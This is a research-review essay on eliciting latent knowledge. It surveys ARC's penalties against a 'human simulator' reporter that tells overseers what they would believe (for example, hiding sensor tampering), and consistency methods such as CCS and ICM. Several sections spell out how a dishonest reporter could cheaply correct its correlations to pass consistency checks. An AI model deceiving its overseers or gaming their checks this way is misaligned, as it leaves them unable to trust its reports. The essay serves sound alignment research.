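The ordinary simulator does slightly better than the spot-checking one here, but spot checks matter if trainers try to rescue the translator by giving specificity more weight than complexity. Multiplying the specificity penalty by 100 raises the ordinary simulator's total with the simple predictor to 181,100. The translator's total could stay at 25,000, but the spot-checking simulator's stays at 3,150. With any weight above one, a reporter can lower its total just by memorizing the predictor, since each memorized bit adds one unit to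 the complexity penalty and removes more than one from the specificity penalty. ARC therefore says the two penalties must have equal weight.

The counterexample still needs a predictor that is short to describe but hard to translate. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room could be one. It has an enormous number of nodes, but every atom obeys the same few laws, so the simulation can reuse the same parameters. The Game of Life is a smaller example, with short rules and a dictionary that may be long. The spot check is easy there, since the reporter can pick a random cell and check whether its next state follows from its neighbours. The same kind of predictor therefore causes trouble for the complexity, time and specificity penalties.

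The counterexample is clearest when the translator is longer than the predictor and the human simulator combined, which may be unusual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the reporter as typically much less complex than the predictor, and thought the penalty had significant promise in that case. The limit on the translator's complexity that Christiano suggested in his reply to Demski also implies that such long translators are rare. In the Game of Life, the dictionary might be much shorter if the reporter could search for patterns that fit what people know about each object, which is the idea behind using consistency to compress the reporter itself. Making the specificity penalty stricter is less promising, because ARC found that an obfuscated human simulator defeats a version that also penalizes reporters for being easy to adapt to other predictors.

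### People in the initial conditions

Besides uniform laws, a predictor needs a model of how the world is likely to start out, including the good chance that a room contains the arrangements of atoms that make up people. Describing those arrangements involves all of the predictor's information about human psychology. A realistic predictor may therefore never be simple enough to memorize easily, even if its laws are.

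Christiano and colleagues reply that people in the initial conditions help both reporters equally. A translator that answers questions correctly and a human simulator both supply information about how the people inside the predictor would answer. Each saves the same number of bits on the human part of the predictor, so the savings cancel. In the example, the translator is 23,900 bits longer than the simulator and would have to save that many more bits on the rest of the predictor, which is impossible if the rest is only 2,000 bits of physical law.

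They expect other attempts to use the people inside the predictor to fail in the same way. They also note that the initial conditions could be simpler than they seem, since a predictor might start from an earlier state of the world and let people evolve. But they say the question is not completely settled.

The reply is weakest for objects in the room other than people. The initial conditions also have to include walls, cameras and diamonds, which the translator's dictionary defines in terms of atoms. Its definition of "diamond" could shorten the description of every diamond the predictor expects to find, and the human simulator contains no such definition. With enough such objects, the translator might make up the difference.

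## Penalizing inconsistency across inputs

ARC's last penalty is for reporters whose answers to many different inputs don't fit together. The predictor stays fixed, whereas the specificity penalty tests a reporter by changing the predictor. Checking consistency across inputs also differs from checking whether several reporters agree about one input. Each answer may look reasonable alone even when the answers together describe a very strange world.

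### Answers that do not fit together

A human simulator answers questions about each video separately. Christiano and colleagues give the example of two worlds with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. The human simulator reports tampering only in the first. Someone who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it, but after seeing both they could ask why such a small difference would have prevented the tampering.

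The pattern is clearer with more inputs. Suppose a thief tapes a photograph over the lens in a hundred versions of the same scene, with the camera at a slightly different angle in each. The edge of the photograph shows in 30 of them. The direct translator reports a theft in all hundred versions, while the human simulator reports one only in those 30. The human simulator's answer changes with the camera's angle, even though such a small change shouldn't affect whether someone steals the diamond.

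Christiano had tried to use this intuition earlier in 2021. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, he compares how an AI represents a room with a cat and an empty room whose hacked camera shows a cat. The human simulator gives the same answer for both, that there is a cat in the room. But if the hack were slightly clumsier and a person could notice it, the simulator's answer would change completely. An honest map between the AI's world-model and a person's should be more continuous, with similar situations in one corresponding to similar situations in the other.

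Similarity is hard to define, so he considered changes that people can describe, such as turning the camera a little to the left. Let *f*′ make a change *t* in the AI's picture *s*′, let *f* make the same change in the person's picture, and let *c* be the honest map from one to the other. The condition is roughly

*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) = *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′)).

Making the change and then translating should give the same result as translating and then making the change. Christiano couldn't get this to work because it is very hard to learn *f*′, the effect of the change on the AI's internal picture, without going through the human simulator's mapping. The later penalty doesn't need *f*′ because it runs the predictor again on a different input instead of editing its internal state.

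### Asking a person about the statistics

ARC's algorithm goes as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe, with a complete list of its possible values.
2. Draw an opening scene and a plan, have the predictor sample a course of events, and ask the reporter which value fits best.
3. Repeat this many times and convert the counts into a probability distribution.
4. Show the distribution to a person, who decides how implausible it is. That judgement is the penalty.

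The person judges whether a good predictor and an honest translator could plausibly have produced these statistics together, which doesn't require knowing the right answer for any single input. A strange pattern might mean that the reporter uses a different model from the one that makes the predictions, or that the world really has this pattern for reasons the person doesn't understand. The person has to weigh these two explanations.

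People's expectations about such statistics can be rough. Someone might know only that one event makes another more likely, that a probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two events are nearly independent given a third. As with the checks for the specificity penalty, it is difficult to allow for people's mistakes without letting every reporter pass.

Choosing quantities at random would also waste most of the effort, since few would reveal anything. ARC suggests searching for the checks most likely to expose a bad reporter. It has no general method for finding them, and in practice would rely on highly skilled people to devise checks case by case.

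### Two provers who cannot communicate

ARC compares the penalty to a result about interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of true claims and gives a lying prover almost no chance of convincing it of false ones.

A single prover hears every question, so it can fit each reply to its earlier ones. It can compute the most convincing reply in polynomial space, meaning that the memory it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. One prover therefore can't convince the verifier of any claim that takes more than polynomial space to check.

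Two provers in separate rooms can agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier asks the other. To lie without being caught, they need answers that stay consistent under every combination of questions, and in general they can't find such answers even in exponential time. This makes a lie harder to prepare for two provers than for one, and the verifier can check many more kinds of claim with their help.

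A reporter answering two different inputs is in a similar position to the two provers. It receives one input at a time, with no information about which other inputs the trainers will compare with that one. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁴⁰ possible scenes, or about a trillion. A bad reporter might have to consider many of these before it could answer a question about one without risking an inconsistency. An honest reporter doesn't need to do this, because all its answers come from the same predictor's model of the world.

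Consistency checks would help the penalty on computation time, which needed training problems that take a human simulator a long time to solve. ARC hoped that answering honestly might become the computationally easiest way to pass the checks.

ARC offers this as an analogy and has no theorem about reporters to match the one about provers. The protocols for two provers come with a proof that lies almost always fail, while a person judging a reporter's statistics has only rough expectations about the world. Christiano and colleagues also note that two cooperating provers who cannot communicate are much more powerful than two competing ones. (Competing provers are closer to AI debate, where two systems argue for different answers. A related idea, cross-examination, appears in work on debate by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*.)

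### Strange correlations

In ARC's worked example of what a person might notice, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

Some of the vault's plans have a harmless-looking property X. For instance, they might repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations as a first step towards corrupting the camera feed. The predictor models this mechanism and gives tampering a 49 per cent chance when X is present. A person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't see why it matters and still gives tampering a 1 per cent chance. The predictor and the person both give the vault a 1 per cent chance of really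 protecting the diamond.

If tampering and protection are independent, the chance that the diamond looks safe when X is present is

- for the predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5%
- for the person: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

ARC rounds these to 50 and 2 per cent. The person can infer from the gap that X somehow helps either to tamper with the camera or to protect the diamond, but not which of the two.

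When the diamond looks safe on the predicted video, the human simulator reports the person's probabilities:

- tampering: 1 / 1.99 = 50.3%
- diamond safe: 1 / 1.99 = 50.3%
- both: 0.01 / 1.99 = 0.5%

When the diamond doesn't look safe, the person concludes that neither happened. Multiplying each of these by 49.5 per cent therefore gives the human simulator's overall figures for inputs with X, which are 24.9 per cent for tampering, 24.9 per cent for a safe diamond and 0.25 per cent for both. Christiano and colleagues give 25, 25 and 0.5 per cent. Their last figure seems to be the chance of both given that the diamond looks safe, without the multiplication. The correct figure makes the pattern slightly stronger and doesn't affect their conclusion.

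Over 1,000 inputs with X, the two reporters would give roughly these counts:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond looks safe | 495 | 495 |
| Tampering | 490 | 249 |
| Diamond safe | 10 | 249 |
| Both tampering and diamond safe | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Both, if the two were independent | 4.9 | 62 |

(These counts assume that the human simulator picks its answers at random in proportion to the person's probabilities.)

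For the direct translator, tampering and safety are independent. For the human simulator, they have a correlation of about −0.32 and almost never occur together, though they would do so in about 62 cases if they were independent.

The negative correlation comes from the way people explain what they see. Once tampering accounts for a safe-looking diamond, there is no need to suppose that the vault also stopped the robber. This normally does no harm, because the person's probabilities become independent again when averaged over videos that occur as often as the person expects. But when X is present, safe-looking videos are about 25 times as common as the person expects, and the effect no longer cancels. In this example, the human simulator's probabilities satisfy

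P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(safe)] = P_H(looks safe | X) / P_AI(looks safe | X).

P_H is the person's probability and P_AI is the predictor's. A ratio of 1 means independence, and here it is 1.99 / 49.5, or about 0.04. If the person expected safe-looking videos more often than the predictor does, the ratio would be above 1 and the correlation positive. Trainers can therefore predict which way the human simulator's answers should be correlated and penalize correlation in that direction.

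To do this, they ask the reporter about four yes-or-no properties: X, tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show whether the person over- or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe when X is present, and whether tampering and safety have the suspicious correlation.

The trainers have to look specifically at inputs with X, because the human simulator's answers look consistent over all inputs. The predictor and the person agree that the diamond looks safe about 2 per cent of the time, and the human simulator reports tampering in 1 per cent of cases, safety in 1 per cent and both in 0.01 per cent, which is perfectly independent. Since tampering occurs in only 1 per cent of all inputs, X can be present in at most about 2 per cent of them. The trainers would need to sample at least 49,000 inputs at random to collect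 1,000 with X. A practical version would need a more efficient way to find inputs that meet such a condition.

Tampering and protection might not be independent. If the vault has the resources for only one of them, an honest reporter's answers will also be negatively correlated. If the honest reporter gives a 49 per cent chance for one, 1 per cent for the other and 0 per cent for both together, the correlation is about −0.10. A human simulator that accounts for the limit gives 25, 25 and 0 per cent, for a correlation of about −0.33. Christiano and colleagues expect the human simulator's correlation to be more negative than the honest reporter's whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability than the person does to the diamond looking safe. But a person who penalizes every negative correlation would penalize the honest reporter too.

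### Whether a bad reporter can look consistent

Under this penalty, a bad reporter has to imitate a person's answer to each question and also look consistent under every check that people can apply. The counterexample works only if some dishonest strategy can pass those checks with less computation than translation takes.

ARC suspects that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People usually need something else to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

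The example of X shows how little one check can settle. Let *t* be the reported chance of tampering when X is present, and *s* the reported chance that the diamond is safe. To match the predicted videos and show no correlation, a reporter only needs

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*) ≈ 0.5.

Many stories satisfy this:

| Story about X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X helps the vault to tamper (the truth) | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
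| X helps the vault to protect the diamond | 1% | 49% | 0.5% |
| X helps equally with both | 29% | 29% | 8.6% |

The second story is the most dangerous, because it would encourage people to approve plans that hack the camera. Its statistics are exactly as consistent as the true ones. Further checks might rule it out, such as comparing inputs where a person can see what the memory accesses do, but a bad reporter could adjust its story to those as well.

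A comment on *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* had described a policy of this kind. The comment notes that requiring certain events to be independent might rule out the human simulator. The policy it describes reports whatever probabilities would score best with the person who later sees the video, so by definition no other policy scores higher. According to the comment, this policy is about as simple as the human simulator, though perhaps slightly slower.

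*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about feedback on an agent's answers. In this paper, the human simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most likely. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and training does not favor any of the agents that perform perfectly over the others, then training may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. A more general lemma covers any training objective that a substantially different goal fits equally well.

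This supports ARC's suspicion without confirming it. A consistency penalty changes the objective, so the lemma applies only if some dishonest reporter also does as well as possible on the checks. The theorem also assumes that training doesn't favor any one of the reporters that answer equally well, which would no longer hold if the checks were combined with a penalty on computation time. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, but the mismatch between their ontologies is central to ARC's problem.

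### Correcting the correlations cheaply

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a bad reporter might pass their own check:

1. Start with the human simulator's probabilities for the current input.
2. Look for properties X, Y and Z such that X is true of this input and human simulation would create a large correlation between Y and Z.
3. Work out whether that correlation would be positive or negative.
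4. Shift the probabilities of Y and Z the other way, without changing what they imply about the video.
5. Repeat until the lower penalty outweighs the worse fit to human answers.

In the example, Y is tampering and Z is the diamond being safe. When X is present and the diamond looks safe, the human simulator gives a 0.5 per cent chance that both are true and splits the rest evenly between tampering alone and safety alone. The bad reporter raises the chance of both to 17 per cent and lowers each of the other two to 41 per cent. All three possibilities still imply a safe-looking video. Over all inputs with X, the probabilities become 29 per cent for tampering, 29 per cent for safety and 8.6 per cent for both, and the correlation disappears. The reporter makes the same correction whenever X is present, so it doesn't need to compare inputs.

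Most of this work takes place in the human's model, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is step 3, which requires finding out whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs with X, but for a huge predictor this could easily take longer than translation.

ARC answers with an intermediate model that is slightly better than the human's but far smaller than the predictor. Suppose the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. When the two smaller models disagree, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the intermediate model to find the direction of the error without running the predictor.

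Suppose that the compute needed to run a model once is proportional to its size, and that the translator reads one in a thousand of the predictor's nodes.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Run the predictor 12 times to find the error | 1.2 × 10¹³ N |
| Translate directly | 10⁹ N |
| Run the intermediate model a million times | 2 × 10⁶ N |

Without the intermediate model, the bad reporter needs 12,000 times as much computation as the translator, but with it the bad reporter needs 500 times less, even if it has to check a million possible correlations. A complexity penalty would count the intermediate model, which the bad reporter has to store, but that adds only 2N however large the predictor becomes.

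A natural objection is that a model of size 2N will miss most of what a predictor of size 10¹² × N understands. It might recognize the memory attack, but some other property might lead to tampering by a mechanism that only the predictor understands. The bad reporter would then make no correction and fail a check on that property, while the translator would pass. If the trainers tested enough such properties and gave the penalty enough weight, training would favor the translator.

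In the discussion of the ELK report, one of its authors replied that the huge predictor may not be much better at predicting. The most suspicious correlations should come from the largest differences between the human's probabilities and the predictor's. A somewhat better model is likely to detect many of these differences, and even a rough estimate of their size is enough to remove most of the correlation. For example, if the intermediate model estimates that the diamond looks safe in 40 per cent of inputs with X, when the true figure is 50, correcting for this estimate reduces the correlation from −0.32 to about −0.08. The bad reporter would be slightly less consistent than the translator but could make up for it by being faster.

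This reply is plausible for attacks that the intermediate model partly understands. It's weaker for attacks that look completely ordinary to that model, where the correlation would stay at −0.32. Neither side gave a reason to expect one kind to be much more common in the checks. The bad reporter could also translate on the inputs that the intermediate model doesn't understand and use the route that takes less computation on the others. That would be close to the weaker result that ARC would accept from a penalty on computation time.

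### When the honest reporter looks less consistent

A bad reporter may have a lower inconsistency penalty than the translator, which is the honest reporter. If the translator always had the lowest penalty, trainers could weight the penalty so heavily that no saving in computation would make up for being less consistent.

A dishonest reporter can get a lower penalty than the honest one by overcorrecting. Suppose trainers expect a negative correlation from human simulators and lower the penalty as the correlation becomes more positive. A reporter that gives a 50 per cent chance of both tampering and safety whenever X is present and the diamond looks safe produces a correlation of about +0.47, while the honest reporter's correlation is 0. Trainers could prevent this trick by not lowering the penalty any further once the correlation reaches zero.

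People's mistakes are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, the vault can either tamper or protect the diamond, but can't do both. If people don't know about this limit, they expect no correlation. The honest reporter's answers have a correlation of −0.10 because they reflect how the vault works, while the bad reporter can report 29, 29 and 8.6 per cent and show no correlation. Giving the penalty more weight now favours the bad reporter, even if that reporter needs a much larger intermediate model to look that consistent.

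Friedl and colleagues prove that predictable mistakes do similar harm in ordinary feedback, because every optimal agent copies them. People's expectations about correlations will contain such mistakes, so a consistency penalty needs a way to tolerate them.

Christiano and colleagues say that a good consistency penalty would be lowest for direct translation, but that designing one seems difficult because people's models have systematic errors. They had "very little idea" whether this problem was fatal to consistency-based approaches. The author who defended the intermediate model would have welcomed a check that solved the problem, and thought the counterexample could probably be extended to such a check, though this wasn't clear.

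ARC described its general argument against these penalties as "very far from watertight". To reject a particular penalty, it would want to write out the checks and the cheating procedure exactly, then verify that the procedure gets a low loss. It hadn't done this even for its own example, and it thought some other check might well give direct translation a large computational advantage. ARC preferred to investigate why a reporter's answers are consistent. Researchers have since used consistency as a training signal in language models.

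## Consistency as a training signal in language models

Several methods search real language models for truth by looking for consistency, without training on correct answers. If truth is the most consistent thing a model represents, these methods should work even on questions that people can't answer.

Most experiments with these methods test whether answers about one fact fit together, such as whether a statement and its negation get opposite answers. This is a simpler check than ARC's penalty, which compares answers about many situations. A human simulator would pass it easily, because a person who believes that the diamond is there also denies that it is gone. The results can therefore show whether consistency identifies the truth in a particular model, but not whether it must do so in ARC's worst case.

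### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's activations without labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

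The probe converts the activations into a probability that each statement is true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ for the "No" statement. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Alone, it would allow a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term rewards confidence and is zero only when the probe gives one of the statements a probability of 0. Alone, it would allow a probe that calls everything false. For the question about cats, the terms work out as follows:

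| What the probe reports | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are probably mammals | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cats are probably not mammals | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both statements are false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both statements are probably true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

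The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. The first two rows have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced evenly between the two options, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7. In a test closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. The misleading examples didn't affect most of the other models,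 so the results for those models don't test whether CCS stays accurate when a model is misled.

These scores measure agreement with the truth, which can differ from what a model believes. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that an agent's own beliefs make most probable. Accuracy alone can't show whether a CCS probe that gets a question wrong has missed what the model knows or correctly reported a mistaken belief.

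### Other features fit the same loss

CCS relies on the idea that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

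[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0,

which is the lowest possible.

They also proved that one can take any probe and reverse its answers to any chosen questions without changing the loss, by replacing each probability with one minus itself. The 0.9 and 0.2 in the first row of the table become 0.1 and 0.8. (This needs a corrected confidence term that treats high and low probabilities alike. With the original term, the loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.)

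The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations could match them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with CCS and two methods that ignore consistency. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most, and the other grouped the activations into two clusters.

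In the first experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and clustering detected the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. The researchers next replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

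A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion, so the model had to infer it. The prompt contained examples in which Alice identified the topic of a text correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers for new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly kept giving the right answers. This experiment is the closest of them to human simulation, because the probes that failed seem to have found what a character would say. In the experiment that stated Alice's opinion, the probe may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

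CCS and PCA also agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Since PCA doesn't use consistency, CCS's results may come mostly from the pairing of statements.

Collin Burns argued that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. They predicted that methods with further consistency checks would have the same problem. But work on CCS continued, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends it with measures of robustness.

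### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to exclude these other features by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled examples. It searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

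α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Suppose the examples are four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false. To use invented numbers, if the labels favour honesty and correct code, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. If they favour honesty and cheating, it might give each only 0.3. With α at 50, the starting value used by Wen and colleagues, the first set of labels scores about −21 and the second about −241.

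The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2, about as much as one label's probability falling from 0.9 to 0.865. Maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most probable, given the current labels.
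3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to relabel the pair and choose the one that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, keep the change with probability e^(−*d*/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor set of early labels. With the published settings, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61 per cent of the time at the first iteration, but about 1 per cent of the time by iteration 2,560.

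The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models that learned from ICM's labels or from labels that people supplied, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
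| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels were correct except in the Alpaca task, where they came from individual annotators. People asked to identify the author's gender were right only 60 per cent of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that people could not have taught with their own labels. But those guesses were nearly random, which makes them a weak alternative to the truth. In ELK, the human simulator's answers express a confident, coherent and false belief. Of these four tasks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing that case.

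Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on the labels. This assistant scored as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels when a production model graded their responses. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model had no way to know about this preference. ICM did no better than chance. They conclude that the method can only draw out concepts already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the examples.

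### Simpler methods and a leak

Wen and colleagues thought that mutual predictability was the main reason for ICM's success. Without the logical checks, the search did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, though on Alpaca it nearly always gave every example the same label. Follow-up experiments in 2026 suggested that the checks mattered more than Wen and colleagues had thought. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues first showed a model a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Even from wrong labels, a model can learn what kind of task it faces and how to format its answer.

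They then used the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. The method doesn't optimize mutual predictability directly, but choosing each answer based on earlier ones probably increases it.

The same researchers found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels. Its logical check required any two answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label, although Wen and colleagues describe it as a rule that two different answers cannot both be true. For example, the candidate answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government include London, Rome and Moscow. All three are wrong, so the check forces the model to label them all true or all false. A model that labels one false therefore gets the others right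 too. ICM's 90.9 per cent thus depends partly on the correct labels, which weakens the best evidence that it favours truth over popular misconceptions.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled 256 examples. Someone without correct labels couldn't have known when to stop the search. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that the larger runs teach a model new things, which elicitation cannot do.

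### When another feature is more salient

A commenter on *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the post that announced ICM, described the method as aimed at an average-case version of ELK. The commenter thought that whether it would help in practice depended on cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind. They used CCS, PCA and the method of repeated rounds. They chose the last of these over ICM because earlier work had found it about as accurate and that it needed much less compute. They also trained probes on correct labels for the easy task of comparing numbers, then tested the probes on harder tasks.

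When a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The researchers attribute the difference to a character's agreement being more salient to the model.

Another dataset contained political statements, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. The prompt was a question about whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except combinations of many PCA probes gave answers that matched the political leaning better than the facts. I think this is the most worrying result for ELK, because these methods found a different concept from the one specified in the prompt.

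Unbalanced data caused further failures. The researchers trained probes to detect malicious computer commands on datasets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe. No method trained on these datasets scored above 0.75 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The probe trained only to compare numbers scored 0.87 on the larger of two models and 0.67 on the smaller. Most of the methods also produced outputs about as confident for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for arithmetic. Combining several probes, or adding the easy labelled task to CCS, helped only in some cases.

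Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and some of their datasets are artificial. But they point out that the failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people use the methods they tested when there are no correct labels to check the results against.

ICM can also recover opinions that have nothing to do with truth. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used it to label survey questions as a particular group would answer them, then gave the labels to a model as examples. On questions about the views of different countries, the model predicted the group's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time, against 71.2 per cent with labels from the real survey. On the views of American political groups, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, the model did about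 8 percentage points worse on both sets of questions.

This fits Farquhar and colleagues' prediction. If the same search can recover the views of both Democrats and Republicans, coherence can't determine which views it finds, so the prompt or the model's own tendencies must. The search also needs a model that represents the group well. Mahbub and colleagues found no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and the labels made one small model worse on three of the four datasets.

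*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements, where it is harder to say what the correct labels are. A commenter on the ICM post used a replication of the method to sort everyday moral dilemmas and explain the resulting labels. The explanation contrasted restraint and self-care with assertiveness and duty, which is a coherent distinction but not one between right and wrong.

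### Coherence as a complexity penalty

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, when each answer can depend on those before it. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, then

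coherence = log₂(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ −1.47.

Without the minus sign, the same number is the length in bits of the shortest code for those answers based on the model's probabilities. Maximizing coherence therefore amounts to penalizing complexity, and the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between copies of a model fits this definition exactly, while ICM optimizes a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others.

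They also prove a guarantee for methods that have some correct labels and many unlabelled questions. Among penalties of this type, the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy comes from the probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the best available approximation of that process.

The theory also implies that coherence should fail when common human beliefs are simpler for the model than the truth, as they may be for a model pretrained on human writing. Suppose such a model assigns probability 2⁻¹⁵ to the full set of answers that people believe and 2⁻²⁰ to the full set of true answers. Coherence then favours the human beliefs by 5 bits, just as ARC's complexity penalty favours the human simulator when translation takes more bits. The guarantee by Qiu and colleagues still holds, but it may be very weak, because it depends on how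 well the model approximates the truth on the questions that matter.

### Rewarding agreement

Consistency can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The usual method samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it, which makes the model more likely to produce them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such agreement provides no independent guarantee of correctness, and that this training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse.

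For example, suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise. The wrong answer wins the vote 68 per cent of the time with 5 samples, 79 per cent with 15 and about 95 per cent with 63. Each win makes the wrong answer more common in the next round. More samples give a more reliable estimate of the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is right.

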